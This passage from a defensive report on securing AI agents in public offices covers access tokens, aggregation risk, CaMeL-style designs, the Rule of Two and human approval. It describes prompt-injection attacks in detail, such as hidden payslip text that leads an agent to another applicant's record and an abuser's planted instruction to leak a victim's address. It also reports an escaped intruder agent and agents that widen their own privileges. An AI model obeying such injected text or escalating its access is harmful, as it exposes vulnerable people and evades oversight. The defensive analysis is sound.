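Record 2210 meets the first condition but not the second, so the decision point denies the request without having to detect that the hidden text is an attack.

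The application number should come from the software that started the run, not from the model, which could supply a false one if hijacked. The office would also have to build the list of records in T from information that applicants can't change. The agent may legitimately need the records of other people in the applicant's household, but an attacker could name a stranger as a household member on the form.

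It also helps to know where the idea for a request came from. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings, and text in one invitation asks the agent to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system refuses to look up the salary because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. This approach is harder to use in the benefits office, where applicants' documents are supposed to influence what the agent does next.

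The result also depends on where the check runs. A check at the email service can identify a valid account and an outside recipient but has no access to the invitation, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the software that runs the agent has access to the whole task, but an attacker might bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking in both places.

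Wei and Xiong describe how information about the task gets lost. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential to send email, and the email service checks only that the credential is valid. A commentary in SC Media suggests that organizations look for such gaps by asking whether each tool that can change something verifies that the user requested the action, or only that the agent may call the tool.

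Valenzuela proposes listing each agent's permitted actions when the organization sets it up, and checking every action against that list. This would stop an agent from posting passwords to an unknown website, but it would allow the request for record 2210, because reading case records would be on the benefits agent's list. The list has to change with each task, which requires [narrower and shorter-lived permissions than most agents have now].

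### Aggregation

Even an access check that accounts for the agent's task can miss harm from combining information. An AI agent handling benefits claims might properly read an applicant's address, household size and disability for three different purposes. Combined for a whole town, those facts would show which homes have a disabled person living alone, and that list would be far more useful to a burglar than any single fact in it.

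Governments have long recognized this problem in classified work. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the standard for classification. The agent that combined shipping schedules, maintenance records and leave rosters could reveal such a connection.

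The order requires anyone who summarizes classified material to carry its markings over to the new document. An agent could do that automatically when its sources have markings. But three unclassified documents have no classification markings to carry over, so the summary would appear unclassified too. Someone has to notice that the combination is sensitive. The order then requires employees without classification authority to protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An agent will do this only if its designers have built it to.

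Need-to-know rules have a related weakness, because they base access on one person's work. An agent that serves thirty analysts may have access to everything any of them needs, although no single analyst needs all of it. Checking each document against the permissions of the analyst who is asking would prevent many leaks, but it would not detect when several permitted documents become sensitive in combination.

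An official can judge 20 documents one at a time but cannot review every combination of them in advance. Twenty documents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in all. A human analyst would rarely try more than a few, and would work slowly enough for colleagues to notice. An agent can search all 20 documents in one run and combine whatever seems relevant.

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits an agent's total use of information according to its task. Two offered partial help by tracking where information came from or where it could go. Capping the number of documents would not be enough, since even three may be too many. Agents also create a more ordinary aggregation risk. The five-country guidance warns that they gather prompts, internal data and access keys in one place, which makes them attractive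 targets.

### New framework or old one

Security specialists disagree about whether agents require a new approach. Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, in a June 2026 commentary for Nextgov, called for a "fundamentally different approach" built for agents rather than adapted from earlier practice. Perplexity (2026), which sells agents, told NIST that they change core assumptions about the separation of code and data, the limits of authority and the predictability of software. But the five-country guidance advises organizations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, and the SANS Internet Storm Center concluded that the lasting lessons of the Hugging Face break-in predate the incident.

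Much of this disagreement disappears in the detailed advice, where Kovalsky's "different approach" largely extends the framework he appears to reject. He and the five-country guidance both recommend that agencies list their agents, give them identities, extend zero trust to them and run checks continuously. The guidance also acknowledges that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

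The SANS analysis concerns an intruder's agent rather than an agency's own. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test with their safety refusals deliberately reduced. It used software flaws and exposed credentials, so isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials are sensible defenses. Those measures are less complete for an agency's own agents. They would also limit the damage from a hijacked benefits agent, but they don't enable a decision point to recognize that the agent is working for an applicant.

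Kovalsky wants each agency to set up a security program specifically for agents, while the five-country guidance says AI security should not be a separate discipline. A dedicated team would develop expertise faster, but it would probably not control the case system's permissions or the mailroom's procedures, where the benefits agent's weaknesses lie.

The other conflict is about whose authority an agent uses. Kovalsky, writing about incident response, wants agencies to treat agents as autonomous actors rather than extensions of a user. Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person and limited by what that person delegated. An agent needs its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from a caseworker's. But if it also has broad authority that doesn't depend on who is asking, people can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves,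 as happened with Hardy's compiler.

FDD takes a middle position that fits the evidence better than either slogan. It identifies gaps in existing NIST publications but sees no need for a new security philosophy. SP 800-53, for example, assumes that an organization can trace logged actions to specific actors, which is difficult when agents create other agents. SP 800-160 has no mechanism for controlling what an agent may do when it calls a tool. FDD also argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. It gives no figures to support "most", but the description fits the procurement, ticket-handling and benefits agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, likewise keeps the established principles but finds that applying them must take account of decisions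 the agent makes itself.

SP 800-207 warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no permission to do. It also allows policies to depend on changing circumstances, so an agency could add the current task to its checks without abandoning zero trust. But agencies lack a standard way to describe a task so that different systems can enforce its limits. Wei and Xiong propose a formal model for this, but they have not yet measured how it works in practice.

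Many organizations have not applied even the old rules. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 publicly reachable tool servers, in which about 41 percent offered tools without requiring a login. An agency with a server like that should fix it before buying new security products. An agency that has already done the basics can test a product sold as a new approach by asking what it would do with the request for record 2210. A product that checks only the agent's account and the server the agent runs on will let the request through.

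## Giving agents their own identity and narrower permissions

The case system can refuse the hijacked request for record 2210 only if it can identify which agent sent the request, whose task the agent is working on and which records that task requires. An ordinary login identifies only the agent. If the agent uses an employee's login, the system can't identify the agent either.

### An account of its own

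The quickest way to connect an agent to a system is to give it a login that already works. A caseworker can type in their own password, or run the agent on a computer where they are already logged in. An IT team can let several agents share a service account, an account meant for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common.

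If the benefits agent uses a caseworker's login, the case system logs every lookup as the caseworker's. If records then leaked, the log wouldn't show which of them had opened the files, and a caseworker who had stolen them could blame the agent. The agent would also have access to everything the caseworker can open, and the office couldn't suspend it without locking the caseworker out.

Agents that share a service account also share its permissions. If one agent reads records and another sends letters, the account needs both permissions, so either agent can read records and mail them out. The access log doesn't show which agent acted, and if the password is stolen, changing it stops both agents.

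The alternative is to give each agent a non-human identity, an account or credential that belongs to that program rather than to a person. The office can then set one agent's permissions, track its actions and suspend it without affecting anyone else. The Australian Signals Directorate's five-country guidance recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that agents and services prove their identities to each other whenever they connect.

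### One request, step by step

Suppose the benefits office replaces the agent's broad account with permissions for one task at a time. A caseworker assigns it application 4471, and the run goes like this:

1. Identity software on the server checks that the program starting up is the approved benefits agent, for instance by looking at which machine and system account it runs on. It then issues the program a private key and a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE is a standard for such program identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. The agent's software can now prove its identity by signing a message with the key, so it never sends a password that someone could copy.
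2. The software shows on whose behalf it is working. It uses OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may view your calendar. OAuth lets people give a program limited access by means of a token, a piece of data that the program presents instead of a password. In a procedure called token exchange, the agent's software sends the office's authorization server a token from the caseworker's login, together with proof of its own identity, and requests a new token for this task.
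3. The authorization server confirms that the office has registered the agent and that the caseworker handles application 4471. It then issues the token shown below.
4. The model requests record 4471, and the software attaches the token. The case system refers the request to the policy decision point, which checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers this record, and allows the request.
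5. Hidden text in the payslip leads the model to request record 2210. The software attaches the same token, and the decision point refuses the request.
6. The software gets a second token to send one letter through the mail system. Both tokens soon expire.

| Part of the token | Content |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The caseworker who handles application 4471 |
| Who is acting | The benefits agent |
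| Where it works | The case system only |
| What it permits | Reading record 4471 and adding notes to it |
| When it expires | Ten minutes after the server issues it |

The model doesn't need the key or the tokens, because the surrounding software adds them after the model chooses an action. Hidden text therefore can't make the model copy them into a letter, as long as they stay out of the context window and any file the agent can open. According to NIST's post, people often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

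The authorization server can work out the permission from three sets of records. Let C be the records that the caseworker may open, A the records that the agent may ever open, and T the records that this task requires. The token should cover only the records that belong to all three:

C ∩ A ∩ T

Including C would stop the helper that the benefits supervisor built for thirty colleagues from opening fraud files for caseworkers who are not allowed to see them.

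Basic OAuth is too coarse for this because its permissions are usually fixed labels such as "read cases", which can't single out application 4471. According to NIST's post, this limitation led to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request a much more specific permission. Anyone who presents an ordinary bearer token can use it, so the post also recommends tying each token to the sender's private key. A thief would then need the key as well as the token.

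### Registration, expiry and revocation

The authorization server in this example refuses tokens to any agent the office hasn't registered. The registry that the five-country guidance recommends would also tie each agent to an authorized role. If a caseworker copies the benefits agent to test new instructions, the copy has no registered identity and can't open any records. If the copy includes the original's key, it might still get in, so the guidance calls for each agent to prove it is running the expected, unmodified code. That proof would not reveal a hijacking, because hijacking an agent doesn't change its code.

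The guidance would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. An agent that can't open a record it needs might otherwise give itself wider access to finish its task. The ban has to cover indirect methods too, such as creating an account with more access and using that instead. Agents may pass permissions to others without approval only if the grant has an explicit expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

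Expiry matters partly because withdrawing a token early can be difficult. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. If the office suspends the benefits agent at 11:00, a ten-minute token issued at 10:59 could work until 11:09. Under the guidance, a central policy decision point checks every request, so the office can block the agent at once, but every agent stops if the decision point fails.

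Companies also want faster revocation. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), summarizing responses to an inquiry by CAISI, NIST's center for AI standards, lists "machine-speed revocation" among the commenters' requests. But even instant revocation doesn't remove data that the agent has already read. Record 4471 would stay in the context window, so the office would also have to stop the run, and it couldn't get back a letter that had already been mailed.

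### NIST's plans and the response

In February 2026 NIST started two efforts on agent identity. The more concrete one is from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could work for agents. The project would cover how to identify agents, grant and delegate access, log actions and track where an agent's data came from. It would produce a practice guide with detailed examples.

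Much of the paper consists of questions, some of them very hard. It asks how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to determine whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources.

The project would initially cover agents inside an organization, where the organization can control them and the systems they use, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. A benefits office would therefore get no help with agents that applicants use to file claims, although these may become common. NIST's post describes such cases as harder because an agency may not be able to tell an agent from a person when the agent has the person's login.

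CAISI announced the second effort on February 17. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. Any guidelines would be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative mainly organizes later work and set no identity requirements that an agency could apply at the time.

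The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Some commenters published theirs, and a few of these challenge the paper's basic approach. Aegis Labs (2026) argued that identity systems built for people and service accounts don't extend well to agents, and that agents need their own category and authorization model. The Box Commons, in *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), said an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence that the agent behaves safely, and called for certification before agents act in sensitive settings. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, raised the more practical problem that separate permissions for each resource are hard to manage at scale. It wants signed permissions that work across systems.

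These commenters promote their own specifications, proposals or products, and a few self-published responses can't represent all 600. The Box Commons has a point that identity doesn't establish safety, but a certificate would have the same limits as any other test of a model. Aegis Labs' objection is partly about labels, since an agency can treat agents as a separate category and still use OAuth to give them permissions.

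Responses to CAISI's separate inquiry on agent security were less divided. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The Technology Policy Institute found that commenters similarly agreed that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, provides a foundation but is incomplete for agents.

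NIST has since published supporting material, but no demonstration. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. On October 27, Booth and three colleagues (2026) published a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and accepts feedback continuously. In November, the listing for Galluzzo's talk still described the demonstration as planned. An agency that wants task-limited tokens this year will have to design much of the system itself.

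### What narrower permissions prevent

Short-lived tokens make theft much less useful. Suppose the office changes a permanent key every 90 days and a thief copies it on a random day. If nobody notices, the thief can use it for 45 days on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. At the pace of the agent that broke into Hugging Face, the thief could take 155,000 to 200,000 actions with the key, but only 12 to 16 with the token, all within one application.

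The same limit stops the payslip attack. Investigators would also find the agent, the caseworker and the application in the log entry for each request. They would still have to be careful about assigning blame, because an action that an attacker caused would also appear under the caseworker's name.

These measures limit which records and tools an agent can use, but not what it does with them. One reader raised this objection in a comment on NIST's post, and another pointed out that an agent can drift from its original purpose even when every authorization is valid.

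Even a very narrow permission can be dangerous. Suppose a benefits applicant has fled a violent former partner, who pays child support. The benefits office has to confirm the amount, and the former partner returns a signed statement but leaves out a date. The agent gets permission to read this one record and send the former partner one letter within the next ten minutes. It needs all of that to ask for the date, but it could also use the letter to disclose information from the record.

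The former partner has hidden an instruction in the statement for the agent to include the applicant's current address in its letter. If the injection works, the agent reads the record and sends the letter. Its permissions cover the record, the letter and the recipient, so the decision point does not block it. The attacker gets only one line from one record, but that may put the applicant's life at risk.

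The office could remove the address from the agent's copy of the record, since the agent doesn't need it to ask about a date. But the agent would need the address for another task, such as confirming where the applicant lives. To prevent the leak in that case, the office would have to control what goes into the letter as well as who receives it.

Narrow permissions also interrupt legitimate work. If application 4471 involves a second household member, the agent needs another record, and someone or something has to approve the request. With 150 applications a day and two such requests for each, a single supervisor would face 300 requests, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour day. NIST's post warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this to an attack in which criminals send repeated login prompts until a tired user accepts one.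 The office would do better to approve ordinary cases by rule, for example by granting access to the records of household members it has already verified, and have people review only unusual requests.

### Obstacles inside government

Many older systems have only broad roles. If the "caseworker" role opens every record, the case system cannot enforce a token limited to application 4471. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told CAISI of a broader gap between the detailed access decisions that agents need and what organizations have put in place.

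An agency can put a gateway in front of the old system. The gateway checks the agent's token, logs in with a broad account and returns only the permitted record. This is much safer than giving the broad account to the agent, because the gateway runs fixed code and doesn't act on text in payslips. But the account still exists, so the gateway becomes a valuable target, and an agent that can reach the old system by another route can avoid the check. The old system's log will show only the gateway's account, so the agency also has to keep the gateway's records.

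US federal employees and contractors commonly log in with a Personal Identity Verification card, which follows the NIST standard FIPS 201-3. The card contains a private key that its holder unlocks with a PIN, so a login is strong evidence that the holder was present. An agent can't insert a card. If a system accepts only cards, the agency may be tempted to run the agent inside an employee's session, which means the agent is again using that employee's login. A certificate for the agent could provide similarly strong proof of its identity, but the agency would first have to change the system to accept it.

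Work outside office hours makes this harder. A caseworker might assign fifty applications at 5 p.m., remove the card and go home while the agent works through the night. The office needs a delegation that outlasts the caseworker's login but ends by morning. It also has to decide what happens to the delegation if the caseworker changes jobs or loses access before then.

Agents can create further agents. The benefits agent, for example, might create one sub-agent to read documents and another to draft the letter. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also act for several people within a single task. The safest rule is that a sub-agent can have only permissions its parent has, and that they expire no later than the parent's. The document reader could then open the payslip but not send letters, even though its parent can do both.

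Enforcing this rule across a long chain is difficult. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. A token can list every agent in the chain, but under the token exchange standard, a system considers only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request. It would therefore not refuse a request because an earlier agent had been hijacked. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry details of the original authorization along the chain and help ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

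The number of identities also grows quickly. If the agent creates two sub-agents for each of 150 applications a day, the office will have 300 new identities daily, or 75,000 in a year of 250 working days. Nobody could review these one by one. The registry could instead list approved types of sub-agent, with a separate record of each sub-agent created and the permissions it received. Without that record, the office could suspend the benefits agent and miss a sub-agent still using a token the agent had passed to it.

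## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A hijacked agent whose token lasts ten minutes and opens only one record can still copy an applicant's address from that record into a letter to a violent former partner. An agency can try to make the model refuse hidden instructions, or it can limit the harm the agent can do when the model follows them. The second approach has held up much better against attackers who adapt, but it usually makes the agent less useful.

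### Filters and training

Besides labeling outside text as data, developers can repeat the user's request after it so that the model gives the request more weight. They scan incoming documents with detectors, which are usually small models trained on examples of injections and harmless text. They also train the main model on attacks that worked on earlier versions. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google trained Gemini on a wide variety of attacks because a model trained on a few handwritten ones may still be vulnerable to new ones.

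*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injections or jailbreaks. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks that learned from their failures succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

| Defense against injection | How it works | Success rate of adapting attacks |
|---|---|---|
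| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Markers in the text; repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Running the task again without the user's request and comparing the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1 percent of the time against the first row and 2 percent against Meta SecAlign. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office instructions. One claimed that company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file, and a detector strict enough to block that would also block a lot of genuine mail. The attacking programs received the detector's confidence score after each try, an advantage a benefits applicant would not have.

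Both models and attackers have improved since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether their attacking agents do better when they remember what worked. Starting with no known methods, the agents hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 percent of scenarios within 150 tries. When they recorded each success and reused it in later scenarios, the rate rose to 95 percent. Someone who applies to twenty benefits offices could likewise record what worked at one office and reuse it at the next.

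In a smaller test that turned on Google's defenses outside the model, a weaker attacker hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries in 6 of 80 scenarios.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a similar jump for attacks through web content. The original injections succeeded on at most 4 percent of 1,024 tasks for each of the seven models tested. After up to 64 attempts with revised wording, attackers succeeded on 31 percent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 percent against the other five. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded much less often when they aimed to make it change something (8 percent) than when they aimed only to influence its answer (41 percent).

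Filters also interfere with legitimate work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more often than fixed attacks did with no detector. Training causes a less visible problem. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found that every trained defense it tested made models more likely to ignore content they should have processed. A benefits agent with that fault might skip the line in a doctor's letter that asks for a home visit.

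An agency should still use filters, since they stop careless attackers with little effort. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them in their five-country guidance but describe input controls as only a partial remedy.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) assumes that hidden text will fool any model that reads it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on his own 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. Suppose a caseworker asks a CaMeL agent to email the employer named on a payslip and confirm the applicant's wage:

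1. The planning model receives the caseworker's request and the list of tools, but not the payslip. It writes a short program that opens the payslip, extracts the employer's email address and sends that address a standard inquiry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the payslip without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the payslip to a second model that has no tools, and asks for an email address. Hidden text can make this model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.
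4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may receive it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits the tags.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy written for that tool. If the policy accepts only addresses from the office's own register of employers, the interpreter refuses this one or asks the caseworker to approve it.

Willison's earlier design lacked the last two steps, so an attacker who could not change the plan could still have changed the address and received whatever the agent sent. With the tags, CaMeL comes close to the parameterized queries that protect databases, because the payslip can only fill a slot in the program.

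CaMeL's developers wrote that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sums up the results as much better security than markers, repeated requests or tool filtering, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The developers did not consider prompt injection solved, because someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

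### Results from 2026

Later, stricter designs have caused a larger drop in the tasks agents complete. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before any tool runs and then checks every flow of information in the plan. No attack on it succeeded in AgentDojo. But turning the flow checks on cut the share of tasks it completed from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because the checks reject any plan in which untrusted data affects an important action. Much legitimate work requires using untrusted data this way. For example, paying an invoice means using the account number printed on it, and assessing a claim means using the income on a payslip.

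SPA also protects stored memory by showing later planners only a description of each saved item. In a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time.

Some of the lost work may be recoverable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents a planner that takes the security policies into account. It completed more tasks with less human help than earlier designs that enforced the same policies but planned without them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes Norway's defense research establishment, describes a checker that tests a plan against rules before the plan starts. In one example, a rule bars an agent in a security operations center from cutting a computer off from the network without the incident response team's approval. If the plan omits that approval, the checker sends it back for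 repair, whereas CaMeL would catch the problem only when the agent reached that step.

Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a CaMeL design on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. Under that design, the model completed 28 percent of them on the first attempt and 57 percent within five attempts.

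An attacker could also still steer the agent using actions its plan allowed. Plans for web tasks often include a branch for closing cookie pop-ups, so the researchers put a fake pop-up in an advertisement. The model that read the screen reported the pop-up's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers added two checks, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

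There is less evidence on how well these designs resist attackers who adapt to them than there is for filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which runs outside the model and restricts its tool calls. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for a standard attack. That is encouraging, but the researchers used a single handwritten attack template, a much weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues gave the filters.

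*INFUSE* tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on an agent's shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer, and found no clear reduction in attacks. One likely reason is that a shell command can do almost anything, which makes a good policy hard to write. An agency can much more easily write a policy for a tool that sends one standard letter.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

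- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes making changes as well as sending data out. The rule therefore covers an agent that deletes firewall logs or saves a false note, even if no data leaves the network.

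Meta's examples show how this limit restricts agents. A travel assistant has to ask the user before every booking, a research agent can browse freely but only in a browser that is not logged in to anything, and a coding agent with access to production systems may read only material from trusted authors. If an office's agent must accept documents from strangers and consult private records, it already has the two properties it is allowed. It can prepare work, but a person or a fixed rule has to control whatever leaves the office.

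An agent may change which of the three properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records. But saved memory can defeat the rule. If one session reads a payslip containing an attacker's text and saves that text in a note, a later session with access to records and outgoing mail could load the note, and the two sessions together would combine all three properties. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in an agent's answers.

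### The benefits agent, redesigned

Checking an application for missing documents is regular enough that no model needs to plan it. A programmer can write the plan once, and the office can review it like any other software. A redesigned run for application 4471 goes like this:

1. The office's software starts the run with the application number and obtains a token for that record only.
2. For each uploaded document, the software calls a reading model that has no tools. The model fills in a fixed form with the type of document, the dates it covers, the amount, and whether the name matches the application. The software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form.
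3. Ordinary code compares the forms with the program's checklist and tags each value with the document it came from.
4. If something is missing, the code ticks the relevant boxes in a standard letter and adds it to that afternoon's mail.
5. The code saves a plain-text note listing the values and their sources. Only a caseworker can mark an income as verified.
6. Anything the form can't capture, such as a letter explaining that an employer has gone bankrupt, goes to a caseworker.

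| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Opening record 2210 | Fails, because the record number comes from the office's software and the token covers only 4471 |
| Putting private details into a letter | Fails, because the letter has boxes to tick and no space for text |
| Leaking data through an image in a note | Fails, because notes are plain text |
| Leaving an instruction for next year's run | Fails, because notes contain only dates, amounts and fixed choices |
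| Making an incomplete application look complete, or changing the income | Can still succeed |
| Sending caseworkers a flood of odd documents | Can still succeed |

The former partner's hidden instruction now fails too, because the model that reads the child support statement never receives the applicant's record, and the letter used to request the missing date has no space for an address.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a useful test for such designs. An agent is secure if an attacker learns no more through an injection than through a genuine request. The standard letter passes this test because an honest applicant also learns which documents are missing.

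False documents remain a problem. Even before agents existed, an applicant who earned $2,400 a month could submit a forged payslip for $900. Hidden text makes a new kind of forgery possible, in which the caseworker sees $2,400 on the page but the model reading it returns $900. The office can make this harder by giving the model a picture of the page instead of the extracted text, so that white-on-white text isn't visible. But Foerster and colleagues also fooled a model with small changes to an image's pixels. Comparing the amount with wage records from another source is a better check, because the applicant can't edit those records.

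In most cases the false value affects only the attacker's own claim, but the former partner could state that he pays $800 a month in support when he pays nothing, and the applicant could lose benefits. Separating the models does not prevent this, so a caseworker should ask the applicant before acting on the former partner's statement.

The redesigned system can't follow up on the bankrupt employer or write a letter that fits the case, as the original agent could. Strictly speaking, it is no longer an agent, because the model doesn't choose any actions. That may be right for such a repetitive task. For a caseworker's unusual requests, the office could keep a separate CaMeL-style agent whose plans caseworkers can read before it carries them out.

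### Human approval

The guidance calls for human approval of actions where an error would be seriously harmful or hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, it suggests approval by several agents. But those agents may share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers who worked on each model separately succeeded against all seven models on 28 percent of tasks.

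People approve far too many of the actions that AI agents ask to take. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

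An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that check its new default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so caseworkers might be more careful than they were. Even so, the testers' refusal rate of 5 percent is low.

How well people judge an agent's requests depends heavily on what the requests show. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve safe and unsafe requests from an agent. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, but the request did not show that the file contained the raw invoices.

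| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain because the study was small. Even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

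Letting people write their own rules in advance did not stop agents from overreaching in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants mostly wrote rules telling the agent to ask them later, and then approved its requests. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that agents carried out under these rules. People seem to take more care with whole plans than with single requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of single requests.

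Approval works best when added to firm limits. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared the two and also tested a worst case in which the attacker controls the model itself.

| Protection | One disguised injection | Up to 25 adapting tries | Attacker controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 4% | 8% | 23%, none severe |
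| Human approval and tracking of untrusted data | 18% | 64% | 100%, all severe |
| All of these together | 1% | 3% | 9%, none severe |

Requiring human approval for only the most severe actions added no protection, because the task limits had already prevented those actions. The full combination completed 97 percent of ordinary tasks, a far higher share than SPA, although the two were tested on different tasks. It required 0.57 approvals per task, which would be about 86 requests a day for 150 applications.

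Approval also takes time. If each of 150 daily letters needed a careful 33-second decision, a caseworker would spend 83 minutes on them, and the last letters would get the least attention. In the redesigned system, ten unusual letters a day would take less than six minutes. Work that needs approval stops overnight. That hardly matters for a letter about a bank statement, but an agent defending a network can't wait until morning for permission to disconnect an infected computer.

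### Graduated autonomy and reversible actions

The guidance recommends giving an agent more independence in stages, and withdrawing that independence if the agent fails. It also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that measure, the network agent could disconnect one laptop without asking, since a technician can reconnect it, but should never delete the laptop's files without approval.

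The benefits office could begin by having the agent draft letters that caseworkers check and send. If they check 1,000 letters and find no serious error, the error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error about 95 percent of the time. The office could then let standard letters go out automatically and check a sample. At 150 letters a day, a rate just under 0.3 percent would still mean a serious error about every two working days. The office has to decide whether it can tolerate that.

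A thousand good letters to honest applicants show almost nothing about whether an attacker could hijack the system, so the office also needs people to attack a copy of it before each new stage. It should repeat both tests whenever the model changes. This need not take long, since the office would process 1,000 letters in seven working days, well within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models.

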